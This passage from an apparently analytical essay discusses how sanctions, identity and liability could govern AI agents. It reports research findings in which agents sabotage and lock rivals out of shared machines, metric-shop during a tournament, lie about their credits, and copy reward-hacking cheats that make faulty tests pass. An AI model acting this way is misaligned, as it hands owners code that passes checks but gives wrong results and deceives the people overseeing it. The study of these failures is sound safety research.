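The researchers expected these results from the design and registered them as checks that the setup worked. The contrast still shows how much a dishonest host can harm the other organisations. An honest host protected everyone as well as the shared record did. Under a dishonest host, agents in A and B were the victims of 32 crimes and were punished 55 times while innocent. C's own agents fared no better. Anchor, a member of C, committed all 71 crimes, 39 of them against other members of C.

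The agents of A and B filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, while the crimes against them rose from 11 to 21. The researchers had expected them to stop filing because the complaints had no effect. They had also expected the agents to strike back, but the agents attempted about as many crimes against C's agents under the cheating host (5) as under the honest one (6). Nobody proposed removing any of C's agents, although the rules allowed it.

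Hyland-Wood and colleagues conclude that agents cannot currently be relied on to notice or correct a dishonest host. That seems a sensible assumption for designers, but the test made the dishonesty hard to detect. The agents were told in their prompt that the platform refused crime tools and that the record proved reported crimes, which was false when the host cheated, and they had only two days to find out. An agent that still trusts its instructions after two days of failed complaints might stop trusting them after a month, particularly if it ran on a stronger model.

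The shared record lets each organisation refuse an action, whereas the members in Baltaji and Varshney's experiment could watch a corrupt leader take bribes but could not stop it. However, because every other organisation must accept an action, C could paralyse its rivals by rejecting everything their agents tried to do. The script never did this, and enforced the rules honestly on A and B. The arrangement stops one dishonest organisation from committing the crimes on the list, but it is not what Abraham and colleagues call 1-immune, because that organisation can still make the others worse off. Requiring only a majority to accept would remove the veto, but a dishonest majority could then approve its own crimes.

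The parties still had to trust the program that carried out the actions. The program ran an action only after the other organisations had accepted it, and the agents had no way to attack the program or the record. Two of the study's three researchers designed the underlying protocol, and all three designed its system of rules. They published their code and data, but the system's security needs to be tested by people who want to break it.

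Doing without a central host has another drawback. Under the rules in *CoordX Types*, each entry is judged only by what came before it, so that no later entry can overturn the verdict. Suppose an agent with 10 credits signs two payments of 10 at once, to different sellers. Both entries follow from the same earlier balance, so both can pass. Hyland-Wood and colleagues have the record label the conflict, for example as "spent twice", and leave the parties to resolve it. An honest host could have put the payments in order and refused the second. Without one, the sellers must again rely on deterrence, though the record gives them excellent evidence of the double spending.

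*From Conversations to Commitments* (2026) examines a similar design, in which agents deal with businesses through a protocol built for social networks. A signature can show that an agent controls a digital identity, but not that it has authority to act for an organisation, and a properly signed order may still be invalid as a transaction. An agent that exceeds its authority could therefore leave a record of properly signed promises that bind no one.

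### Harms that a formal rule cannot express

The strict rule worked because every crime in the town had its own tool. Applying such a rule only requires checking which tool an agent used, on whom and how many times before, so it always produces a decision. These checks don't cover what a permitted message means to the agent that reads it. Hyland-Wood and colleagues note that agents could still insult, mislead or conspire against one another in ordinary conversation, and that they did not measure this.

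The omission matters because most of the crimes were intimidation. In Emergence World, the intimidation tool takes a target and a message, much like the tool for talking. An agent whose threat is blocked could send the same words with the talking tool, which would not count as a crime. Some of the threats that the strict rule seemed to prevent may therefore have been made but not counted.

Blocking a tool also does more harm when the tool has honest uses. The four crime tools had few, so removing them did the residents little harm. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite CaMeL, a system that restricts what a single agent can do with untrusted data. It completed 77% of the tasks in a benchmark, compared with 84% for an agent with no defence. Hyland-Wood and colleagues did not measure the equivalent loss in their town.

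The all-Claude town had no crimes, but it had the most confirmed lies of any town. In nearly all of them, an agent told its neighbours that it had no credits left and would shut down unless they sent some, when its account still held unspent credits. No rule about tools would have prevented these messages, but the credit records exposed the lies afterwards, so a platform could still punish them.

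It would still need a reliable way to find them. Akkil and colleagues had a language model search the logs for deception, then checked its findings against the records. In the Claude town, they confirmed all the lies it found except 11 false claims that agents had spread as declared experiments. In the Gemini town, they confirmed only 5 of 16. Three others were false alarms, and the remaining eight could not be settled from the records. One false alarm was a resident's true complaint that a neighbour had stolen 5 credits and set a building on fire. A court that relied on the model's judgment would have punished the resident for making it.

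## Rules that agents make or erode without a designer

The residents of the simulated town started with laws that its builders had written. Agents that meet in a shared code base may have a dispute that no rule covers, and then they have to fight or make their own rule. In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that put agents in this position by giving them incompatible instructions.

### Three agents and one program

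Three agents running the same model each had a virtual machine. A fourth machine held a Python program, and each agent's task was to rewrite it in a different language. At first, no agent knew that the others existed. Anthropic watched each group for four hours and ran 120 episodes per model.

The agents' task was only to rewrite the program, but agents of every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another. They shut down rivals' work, locked rivals out of the shared machine and disguised their own programs as somebody else's.

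Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended:

- **Force:** one agent locked the others out.
- **Passivity:** all but one agent gave up and refused to go on.
- **Truce:** all the agents agreed to a resolution.
- **No settlement:** the conflict was still going when time ran out.

Most episodes with the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly reached a settlement within two hours, and 98% of the Mythos 5 episodes ended in a truce. In many of the successful episodes, the agents worked out that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. They left written apologies, removed their sabotage and asked a human to step in.

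The 98% figure describes only how the episodes ended. In some Mythos episodes, one agent first won by force and only later restored the others' access. Anthropic notes that its Mythos models often succeeded in locking out their rivals before making peace, so greater ability did not simply make agents more cooperative. The apology would do little for an owner whose live service had broken down in the meantime.

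Every group in Anthropic's experiment also consisted of three copies of one model, so the experiment can't show whether a truce would survive one agent that refuses to take part. A Mythos 5 agent that stood down while an Opus 4.6 agent kept fighting would probably lose the program.

A simple limit on what each agent could change would have helped more than any truce. One Mythos Preview agent noted that its full administrator rights allowed it to shut the others out. If each agent had worked on its own copy, and only a person could replace the live version, no agent could have won by force.

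### The tournament

In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents held a tournament to settle which programming language to use. They compared how well the program performed in each language, and the winner took over the code base. The agents had built a small institution, with an agreed procedure and measure, that was far less wasteful than fighting. Everyone accepted the result, and the losers kept to it.

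The contest was less neutral than it looked. In the episode Anthropic describes, the agent assigned to use Rust looked for measures that the others would accept as fair but that would probably favour Rust. In one reasoning trace, it reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Rust won, and the agents working in Go and TypeScript stood down.

The agents' consent is not evidence that the contest was fair. Suppose that winning is worth 9 to each agent, and that fighting gives each a one-in-three chance of winning but lowers its payoff by 4. An agent that fights can expect 9/3 − 4 = −1. Now suppose the Rust agent proposes a tournament that has no such penalty, and that it will win 80% of the time, leaving the others 10% each. The others can expect 0.9, which is better than −1, so they should accept. Once they have lost, standing down gives them 0, which is still better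 than fighting. As with the lopsided deals that the folk theorem allows, the agents only have to prefer the arrangement to open conflict.

With the same payoffs, such a peace would break down if a loser had a 60% chance of winning a fight. It could expect 9 × 0.6 − 4 = 1.4 from fighting, so it would do better to start a fight. The tournament is therefore stable among selfish agents only if none of them can easily overpower the rest.

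A more serious problem is that the losing agents gave up their users' instructions without the users' agreement. A user might have wanted Go because the company's staff could maintain nothing else, and no performance test would have picked that up. No outcome could have satisfied all three instructions, but the choice belonged to the users. A truce in which agents stop, undo the damage and ask a human leaves that choice open, while a tournament does not. Anthropic counts both as truces, so the 98% can't be read as the share of episodes that ended safely.

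Anderson thinks it is now important to know how readily agents will drop their own task for one a group assigns, because strong deference to the group makes large-scale collusion more likely. He reports that OpenAI believes it encouraged such deference by training agents to work under an orchestrating agent, and that this played an important role in the Hugging Face incident. According to i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026), the research organisation METR documented a case in which agents persuaded another agent to end its own run for the group's benefit.

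Training agents to stick to their own task no matter what would bring back the sabotage. A narrower rule seems better, under which an agent may pause its task for other agents but only its user may cancel it. It is also unclear how far the truces arose without a designer. Anthropic calls the tournaments emergent, but Anderson suspects that Anthropic trains its models to work with other agents much as OpenAI does, and such training may have taught Mythos 5 to give way.

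### A cheat that the system accepts

Agents can also erode a rule they were given. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in teams of programming agents. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass the automated check that grades it. Each agent received a problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Agents were instructed not to tamper with the tests or write code that singled out the test inputs, and to stop and explain why if the task was impossible.

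Honest agents could therefore either hand in correct code and fail that test or report the test as wrong. A cheating agent made the test pass, for instance by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected. This is an unsafe defection because the owner gets a program that passes its checks but gives wrong results.

Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents from six commercial models, counting an agent once for each round it worked. At least four-fifths of that total comes from GPT-5.6 Luna.

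In one experiment, teams of 4 or 16 agents shared a file showing the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. A program labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it did not. Correct code failed these tests, while code that cheated passed. In the first round, when the file was empty, 33% of agents cheated. In later rounds, 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

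The gap between 94% and 4% probably overstates the effect of seeing the cheat. The agents' own teammates produced the cheats, and a problem that tempts one member of a team is likely to tempt the others. Vaid later dealt with this by planting the file's contents. A single accepted cheat then raised cheating from 44% to 96% with GPT-5.6 Luna, from 9% to 86% with GPT-4.1, and from 17% to 58% with GPT-5.6 Terra. The effect is therefore real and large, but Luna's starting rate was much higher than 4%.

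The base rate of cheating was high because agents were told that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When Vaid told this to some agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, without any bad example to follow. Among agents in teams that had an empty file and did not read that sentence, 4 of 68 cheated.

### What others do and what the rule says

Psychologists call what members of a group are seen to do a *descriptive norm*, which can differ from what the rule requires. In Vaid's teams, the ban on cheating stayed in every agent's instructions throughout, but the accepted cheat changed what an agent could expect to happen if it broke the ban.

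Norms depend on expected disapproval, and an agent that sees cheating accepted has reason to think that nobody will object to it. The agent can also see that the system rejects honest code. The group is then in effect punishing agents that follow the written rule, which leaves them little reason to keep following it.

The table shows how often GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated under different conditions. The rows come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

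| What the agent saw | Cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing (working alone) | 7% |
| Only a statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| A teammate's cheat without a label | 64% |
| A teammate's cheat labelled accepted | 96% |
| The same, plus a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and the teammate had been penalised | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which rejected all but one of 172 | 34% |

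Vaid's main explanation is that agents treat acceptance as permission. Agents copied the same cheat more often when the file labeled it as accepted, which supports this explanation. Some agents also gave the acceptance as their reason.

But even an unlabelled cheat raised cheating far above the level for agents working alone. Vaid offers a second explanation, that the cheat shows agents how to pass a test they otherwise could not. Another result is consistent with this. Agents copied an accepted cheat in 84 of 84 cases when the file presented it as a teammate's work, and in 72 of 84 when the file presented it as the agent's own earlier attempt. If agents were mainly following their peers, the second figure should have been much lower. Social influence probably accounts for only part of what looks like contagion.

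The AI reviewer's result is also hard to interpret, because the experiment had no comparison group of agents that saw no cheat. Vaid concludes that rejecting a cheat offers little protection, since 34% of agents still cheated after seeing one that the reviewer had judged. But in the first team experiment, 33% had cheated with an empty file, and without a comparison group we can't tell whether seeing a rejected cheat increased cheating a lot or hardly at all.

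### A teammate's penalty

The audit line is a small test of deterrence. Agents learned from it that a teammate had been penalised for the same cheat, and 68% cheated anyway. The line did not include the amount of the penalty or a warning that the next cheat would be penalised too.

Punishing a peer had a much stronger effect in a different setting. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026), 12 models bought printer toner for a company. For large purchases, a regulation favoured suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. When enforcement was weak, telling the agent that another company had been fined raised compliance from 8% to 92% for Grok 4.1 Fast and from 12% to 80% for Gemini 3 Flash.

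News that another company had escaped an audit had the opposite effect, but the fall was statistically reliable in only two of the 12 models. These agents seem to have learned more from seeing a company sanctioned than from seeing one escape. One likely reason is that they could compare a fine with a saving in dollars, which Vaid's agents could not do.

Mentioning a fine could also weaken the rule. When the prompt said that the regulation required certified suppliers and mentioned no penalty, Gemini 3 Flash complied every time. When the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, compliance fell to 34%. Buying from the uncertified supplier also saved $2,400, so breaking the rule paid on average unless the fine was certain. The prompt had given the agent a fine to compare with the saving, and the fine was too small. With a fine of $7,200 and a likely audit, compliance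 returned to 100%. An institution that publishes its penalties, as the regulator in the Cournot market did, should therefore first make sure that they are large enough.

### Spread through a network

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents to see how far cheating would spread from a single agent. Each agent could see the previous round's unlabelled code from six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest code.

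On the first of two problems, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

Much of the early cheating cannot have come from the planted cheat. The planted agent had only six neighbours, about 3% of the 191 agents in its network that were not planted, yet 11% cheated in the first round after its cheat appeared. A further experiment by Vaid suggests that seeing honest work repeatedly rejected can itself push agents towards cheating. When agents saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14% cheated, compared with none of those with an empty file.

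Nobody cheated on the second problem, which supplied a third of the networks' submissions, although each of those networks also had a planted cheater. The evidence that cheating spreads through networks therefore comes from a single programming problem. It shows that a cheat can spread far, but doesn't show that this usually happens.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, worked out when a rare cheat should grow or die out. Suppose each agent reads k submissions that passed the check before writing its own. Let θ be the probability that it cheats if exactly one of them is a cheat, and u the probability that it passes honestly if none is. When cheats make up a small share x of the passing work, an agent sees one with a probability of about kx, and so cheats with a probability of about kθx. Honest agents add passing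 work at a rate of about u. The share of cheats in the next round is therefore roughly

(kθ/u) × x.

Cheating grows if kθ is greater than u, the share of problems agents solve honestly, and shrinks if it is smaller. With k = 5 and θ = 0.1, kθ is 0.5, so the share of cheats falls by more than a third each round if agents solve 80% of problems honestly and doubles if they solve only 25%.

Vaid's results show the worst case, because correct code could never pass the faulty test. That made u zero, and every accepted submission was a cheat. In ordinary software work, agents would see many honest solutions that had passed. When Hu and colleagues used their full set of tasks, honest work generally diluted the cheats as agents built on one another's code. On hard tasks, where honest successes were scarce, cheating sometimes persisted or grew after the agent that started it left. Owners should worry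 most about tasks their agents can barely do and tests that are wrong.

### Warnings and other remedies

Honest agents could often stop cheating from spreading by warning their teammates. In one experiment with unlabelled code, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. After one honest teammate posted a warning in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule, 12 of 80 cheated, and after two warnings, 2 did. A message from the cheater recommending its method made no difference. In the large networks, warnings held cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% when honest agents said nothing.

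Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted the cheat. After the same warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat was unlabeled and 82% when it was labeled "accepted". The warning's location also mattered. A note that an honest agent left in the shared file, above its own code, had almost no effect.

All these warnings were true. Vaid did not test a misaligned agent that posts false warnings, for example to make rivals abandon correct work. Ye and Steinhardt's fine-tuned agents filed false reports without prompting, so such agents could easily exploit a team that learned to obey every warning.

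Vaid recommends that a system mark work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and suggests letting honest agents reverse an acceptance. Hidden tests look like the better protection because they keep the false signal from appearing, while a power to reverse acceptances would be open to the same abuse as false warnings. But hidden tests can also contain mistakes, and an owner who wrote one wrong test may well write another.

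Starting a new conversation also reduces cheating. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation in 70% of cases, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty file. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Most of the effect therefore came from what the agent had just read in the conversation. It may be harder to remove in a shared workspace, such as the message board that OpenAI's agents rebuilt in the Hugging Face incident.

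### Agents that keep the rule

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. It almost certainly understood the cheat, because it could see the code, so its refusal seems to reflect a real difference in how it treats rules.

That doesn't mean one developer's models are safe and another's are unsafe. Hu and colleagues used a different kind of cheat and found that an older Claude model, Opus 4.7, often copied it, while GPT-5.5 hardly ever did on its first attempt. An owner would have to test a model on the kind of work it will do.

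Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, ran a similar small experiment on two other Claude models, Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Mawer asked the coding tool Claude Code to fix a failing test that no honest change to the code could satisfy. In some versions, the code base already contained a similar cheat, with a comment that somebody had approved it. Neither model copied the cheat in any of the 200 runs. This agrees with what Vaid found for Opus 5.5. It does not contradict the results for the OpenAI models, because the experiment covered only one tiny program and one family of models.

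Mawer was more troubled that no agent removed the old cheat in the 80 runs where the code contained it. The agents behaved like second-order free riders, though they may have had a good reason, since Mawer had asked them to fix one test and not to clean up the rest. But the approved cheat stayed in the code, where the next agent to open the file might copy it.

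## Whom a sanction can reach: copies, operators and owners

Fines, bad reputations and removal work only if others can still recognise the target when the penalty is applied. If the owners of a code base ban an agent for writing a cheat into it, whoever runs the agent can start an identical copy a minute later under a new name and with a clean record. The ban doesn't deter anyone because nobody loses anything by it.

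AI agents are poor targets for sanctions. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, point out that agents' identities are transient, so dismissal and liability do not work on them as they would on an employee. Idowu and colleagues add that there is no accepted threshold at which a modified model becomes a new one. A platform therefore has to choose whose record a violation goes on. The operator can escape a record tied to one running copy by restarting the agent, while a record tied to the model punishes every other customer who uses it. A record tied to the person or firm behind the agent is harder to escape, and that party can also choose a better agent or supervise it more closely.

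### What free names cost everyone else

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied this problem on the early internet, where people could start over with a new email address. In their model, players meet random partners in a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get 1 each and two defectors get 0. A defector who meets a cooperator gets 2, and the cooperator loses 1. After each round a fixed share of the players, α, leave for good and newcomers take their places. Everyone can look up what each name has done, but anyone can take a new name for free.

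Nearly all players would cooperate if names were permanent and each player cooperated with everyone except those who had broken this rule in the previous round. But a player who can change names freely can defect, gain 1, and return as a newcomer whom others trust. The whole population could deter this by retaliating permanently, but a single slip would then end cooperation for everyone, and Friedman and Resnick expect that somebody would defect just for fun.

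A sturdier solution is a system of dues, in which newcomers cooperate with established players who sometimes defect on them. If a tenth of the players leave each round, the population is large and mistakes are rare, established players need to defect on newcomers in about 58% of rounds. A newcomer then expects to earn 1.11 less in its first round than an established player. A cheat has a 90% chance of still being in the game to suffer that loss, so taking a new name lowers its expected payoff by 0.9 × 1.11 = 1, which equals its gain from cheating. If established players treated newcomers any better, a player would gain by cheating and then taking a new name.

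Genuine newcomers pay the same dues, although they have done nothing wrong. This lowers the average payoff from 1 to

1 − α/(2 − α) ≈ 0.95.

Friedman and Resnick prove that no other equilibrium does substantially better in a large population with occasional mistakes.

The 5% loss grows with turnover. If a quarter of the players leave each round, the average falls to 0.86. If 40% leave, a cheat who takes a new name loses only 0.96, even when established players exploit every newcomer, so dues no longer deter cheating. Owners often start an agent for one task and then shut it down, so turnover could easily be that high if every such agent had its own name.

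In the model, each player can also use only one name at a time, but an operator can run hundreds of agents at once and have them vouch for one another. Computer scientists call this a *Sybil attack*. Reid and colleagues cite security researchers who found only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, or about 88 agents per person. Running that many agents is not in itself abuse, but a reputation score that counted endorsements there could count the same person 88 times.

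### Fees, deposits and irreplaceable names

A platform could charge a fee for each new name instead of letting established players exploit newcomers, but owners differ in wealth. Friedman and Resnick consider a population in which money matters a hundred times less to some players than to others. If a tenth of players leave each round, the fee would have to be about 111 to stop a wealthy player from cheating and rejoining. A poor player can expect to earn only 10 in total by cooperating, so any fee it would accept is too low to deter the wealthy one.

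A deposit costs honest owners less than a fee, because they get the money back. Like a fine, it must be larger when violations are harder to prove, so an owner short of cash may be unable to raise it. Somebody must also decide who forfeits a deposit, which brings back the problems of false accusations and corrupt enforcers. Friedman and Resnick prefer fees partly because nobody has to make that decision.

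Software can sometimes make the decision. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) suggests that agents could use smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that move money when set conditions are met. Like other enforcers that run fixed code, smart contracts can act only on what they can check, so they suit digital payments better than an agreement about the condition of a building.

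Friedman and Resnick propose giving people names they cannot replace. An intermediary issues each person at most one such name per community, such as a group of related support forums. People may still use ordinary names, but others will distrust anyone who does. In their model, this restores almost full cooperation without fees or dues.

The intermediary does not need to know which name belongs to whom. Friedman and Resnick compare the method to a sealed envelope containing a sheet of carbon paper and a letter with the chosen name. The intermediary checks who sent the envelope and signs the outside, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the letter. The sender opens the envelope and has a certified name that the intermediary has never seen. The intermediary could still guess whose name it was if it appeared in the community right after the request, so the sender should wait before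 using it.

For AI agents, the limit would have to apply to owners, because copying an agent costs almost nothing. Reid and colleagues suggest one root credential per person, with each agent's identity linked to a person. Companies would need a similar rule, or an owner could get a new name by registering another company.

### Tying an agent to someone answerable

Chan and colleagues use the term *agent infrastructure* for systems outside the agents that shape how they interact. One part is identity binding, which they compare to licence plates. It means checking the identity of a person or company and linking it to an agent or its actions. The identity need not be public, because an intermediary could hold it and release it only when needed, such as for legal action. This protects people with good reasons for anonymity, such as whistleblowers, but a leak from the intermediary would expose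 them all.

An agent ID marks a particular running agent. It can also connect helper agents to the agent that created them, which matters if an agent splits a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces. The login tokens that agents already use cannot do this or link an agent's activity across services.

An ID could also carry certificates, for instance to show that a person reviews the agent's actions. Website certification is a discouraging precedent. The company TRUSTe certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. Owners with something to hide may be especially keen to buy a certificate, and Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the sites TRUSTe certified were significantly less trustworthy than those without its certificate.

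Once an agent has a lasting ID, a platform can withdraw its access. Idowu and colleagues describe three levels of exclusion: confining an agent to low-value dealings, suspending it for a fixed time, and banning it permanently. A platform could also take away particular tools, which works even when losing money would not deter the agent.

Chan and colleagues suggest giving agents their own interface to a service, separate from the one people use. If a malicious message began spreading from agent to agent, the service could shut down that interface without cutting off people. But agents can increasingly use websites designed for people, so a banned agent might switch to the human interface.

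Incident records also depend on lasting IDs. The other party to a deal may see harm that the developer cannot, especially when the agent runs on its owner's computer, but investigators may be unable to trace an anonymous agent from that party's report. Existing records are incomplete too. Reid and colleagues note that public databases mainly collect harms that are already public, while companies have reason to keep quiet about failures they discover internally. An agent with no recorded incidents may therefore have caused harm that nobody reported.

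### What companies and standards bodies have built

Payment companies have gone furthest in tying an agent's actions to a known person. Mastercard launched Agent Pay in Australia in January 2026. Some cardholders at two large banks can authorise an agent to buy things for them, and the merchant, the merchant's bank and the cardholder's bank can all see that an agent made the purchase. Visa and Stripe launched similar systems in the same period. Each purchase runs through the account of a customer the bank knows, so the bank can bill that customer.

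Other projects aim to identify the company behind an agent. *Verifiable LEI model answers who sent an AI agent* (McConvey, 2026) describes a proposal to base payments by agents on verifiable company identities. The proposal comes from GLEIF, the body responsible for the legal entity identifier, a code that identifies companies in financial transactions. Nvidia's new platform combines controls on agents as they run with optional hardware monitoring, according to *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026).

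General standards are at an earlier stage. The US standards agency NIST has discussed agent identity in two blog posts, which are not standards. Fisher (2026), in *Back to the Future*, argued in August that agents need a strong identity foundation, and Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, proposed design principles in October. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that identifying agents was a recurring theme at the Internet Engineering Task Force's recent San Francisco meeting, where one exploratory session dealt with tracing delegation. US federal agencies also have no unified system for establishing an agent's identity, according to the official Doug Cossa, quoted in PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

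The main gap is institutional. Reid and colleagues consider the technical formats for digital credentials mature, but find no widely trusted body that issues them to agents. Commercial platforms can issue IDs to their own agents, but people who run agents on their own machines have no equivalent of Let's Encrypt, which gives websites security certificates free and automatically.

Withdrawing a credential is also difficult without a central provider, because there is no reliable way to notify everyone who might check it. Until they find out, the withdrawal hardly works as a sanction. Credentials that expire quickly reduce the problem but are awkward for agents that run for months.

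### Making owners and operators pay

Liability moves the penalty from the agent to its owner (the person or firm it acts for) or its operator (whoever runs it), often the same party. This can deter harm even by an agent that ignores fines, because the owner cares about money.

Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of causing 10,000 of damage to outsiders, and supervision costing 60 would lower that chance to 0.5%. An owner who is not liable saves 60 by leaving the agent unsupervised. A fully liable owner pays for supervision because it cuts expected damages from 200 to 50, saving more than it costs. For the same reason, the liable owner would pay 60 more for an agent that reduced the risk by the same amount.

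This fails if the owner cannot pay. An owner with only 3,000 can lose no more than that, so supervision saves 1.5% of 3,000, or 45, which is less than the 60 it costs. The owner must have more than 4,000 at stake for supervision to be worthwhile. A platform could require a deposit of that size or proof of insurance before admitting the agent. But an owner whose insurer pays for everything has little reason to supervise, so the premium has to fall when the owner supervises, or the owner has to bear part of each loss. Chan and colleagues raise the same concern about systems that reverse an agent's mistaken transactions, and suggest similar remedies.

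Liability also fails if victims cannot find the owner. If they find the owner only one time in three, supervision saves the wealthy owner 50, again less than it costs. Better identification therefore raises the expected penalty, just as a larger penalty would. If the owner profits from the violation, as sellers do when their agents keep prices high, supervision also costs it those profits, so the expected penalty has to exceed them.

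Sometimes investigators can find every owner and still have nobody to blame. Reid and colleagues distinguish harm whose records are incomplete from harm that arises from many individually reasonable actions. Better logs help only with the first kind. Suppose ten owners' agents all sell as a price falls and together cause a crash. One owner could spend 40 on a slower, more cautious agent and reduce the damage by 100. If a court divides the damages equally, that owner saves only 10, so it won't spend the 40. Charging each owner for the damage its agent added would fix the incentive, but often nobody can calculate that amount.

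Reid and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which role or system owner will be accountable, which gives operators a clear responsibility even when no agent made the decisive mistake. Accountability encourages care only if the accountable party can change how the agents behave. A platform that sets the trading rules is therefore a better choice than a firm that only supplies one of the agents.

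Other owners are out of reach because they are anonymous, live abroad or no longer exist. An agent may outlive the company that started it, or somebody may have set it up to act on its own behalf. Reid and colleagues leave it to lawmakers to decide whether the law should then treat the agent itself as a legal person. Making such an agent liable would achieve little unless it held assets and had some reason to keep them.

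### Sanctions in the three Australian tiers

Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the least governance that any two interacting agents share. The table shows only those of their many controls that could serve as sanctions, and adds their main weaknesses.

| Tier | What the agents share | Available sanctions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation governs them all | Shutdown, loss of permissions, action against the responsible manager | Shared accounts hide who is responsible |
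| Federated governance | Several organisations accept common rules | Suspension, contract penalties, forfeited deposits, a shared record of conduct | Each organisation sees only part of what happened |
| Open environments | At most, voluntary standards | Refusal to deal, loss of standing among those who use the same standard | An agent can return under another name |

Under singular governance, the organisation can stop any agent and knows whose it is, if it has kept track. If several teams' agents use one account, the log records what happened but not who was responsible. Helper agents can also keep running after the organisation shuts down the agent that created them. Reid and colleagues recommend passing the shutdown signal to every helper and giving each a time limit in case the signal fails.

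Under federated governance, no organisation can intervene in another's systems, so sanctions depend on what the organisations have agreed. Reid and colleagues imagine a buyer who mistakenly lets a purchasing agent spend $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000 during the negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new one. The buyer cannot cancel the deal alone and has to use the marketplace's dispute process. If the marketplace holds buyers to such deals, buyers have a reason to make their agents check the limit again before signing. If it always cancels them, sellers lose deals because of buyers' carelessness.

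Disputes also need evidence from both sides. Reid and colleagues propose that each organisation sign the records of its own agents' actions. A signature doesn't prove that the record is true, but it stops the organisation from changing its account later. The body that runs the shared system also needs checking, as the cheating host in the simulated town showed.

In open environments, nobody has the power to fine or remove an agent everywhere. Reid and colleagues advise organisations either to restrict their agents to narrow tasks or to join others in adopting shared standards, and to treat unknown agents as untrusted in both cases. This resembles the distrust of newcomers that Friedman and Resnick describe, and it again disadvantages honest newcomers. Payment systems such as Agent Pay may partly make up for the lack of a general power to sanction. A bank can refuse an agent's payments even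 if it has no control over the agent's other actions, which brings one part of an open market under common rules.

An organisation can enter this tier without noticing. For example, a company that builds a customer-service agent for people may assume that it governs the whole system. Once customers send their own agents, the company is dealing with agents it cannot identify or suspend.

The framework helps identify who could impose a sanction, but it draws on existing research and conversations with industry and does not test which sanctions deter. Reid and colleagues also leave out cases in which the people behind an agent break the agreed rules. Penalties on owners matter most in these cases, because an owner who wants the violation will not correct the agent voluntarily. Under federated governance, the other members can at least suspend that owner and keep its deposit. In an open environment,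 other participants can refuse to deal with the owner's agents only while they can recognise them.

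## How far the comparison with human norms holds

Refusing to deal with a known cheat is one of the oldest human sanctions, and it works without police. In medieval Iceland, an official called the lawspeaker declared the rules, but private individuals had to enforce them, as Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) note in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*. Merchants still take their business elsewhere when a firm breaks a contract. If strangers with conflicting interests can keep order this way, AI agents may be able to do the same.

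*Building AI for the Democratic Matrix* (Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the strongest case for the comparison. It builds on a theory by Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast, in which a group needs a shared way of classing behaviour as acceptable or punishable, and members who punish violations even when they are not the victims. Punishment can be anything that leaves the violator worse off, from mockery to exclusion. The theory assumes only that members pursue their own interests, so it is not limited to people.

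Language models also have an advantage over earlier software because they have learned from a vast amount of human writing about promises, fairness and reputation. Enforcing norms may not require a special human faculty either. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* argues that much of it comes from general learning. People feel good when they see familiar behaviour and are friendlier to whoever does it, while unfamiliar behaviour makes them uneasy and less friendly. A model can learn which behaviour is familiar, but it may not feel uneasy when it encounters something unfamiliar.

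Hadfield and colleagues use *normative competence* for the ability to notice sanctions, work out which behaviour caused them and adjust. *Normative compliance* means following the rules even when a violation would probably go unpunished. An agent with only normative competence may be better at breaking rules unnoticed. *I Know I Should* uses "competence" more broadly, to include caring enough to do what others expect.

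### Harmless rules as a test of enforcement

*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) distinguishes important rules, which directly benefit somebody when others follow them, from "silly rules", which do not. For example, men among the Awá people of Brazil put only dark feathers on their arrows. Others mock the one man who uses bright feathers, and he does not socialise with the rest of the village, although his feathers harm nobody.

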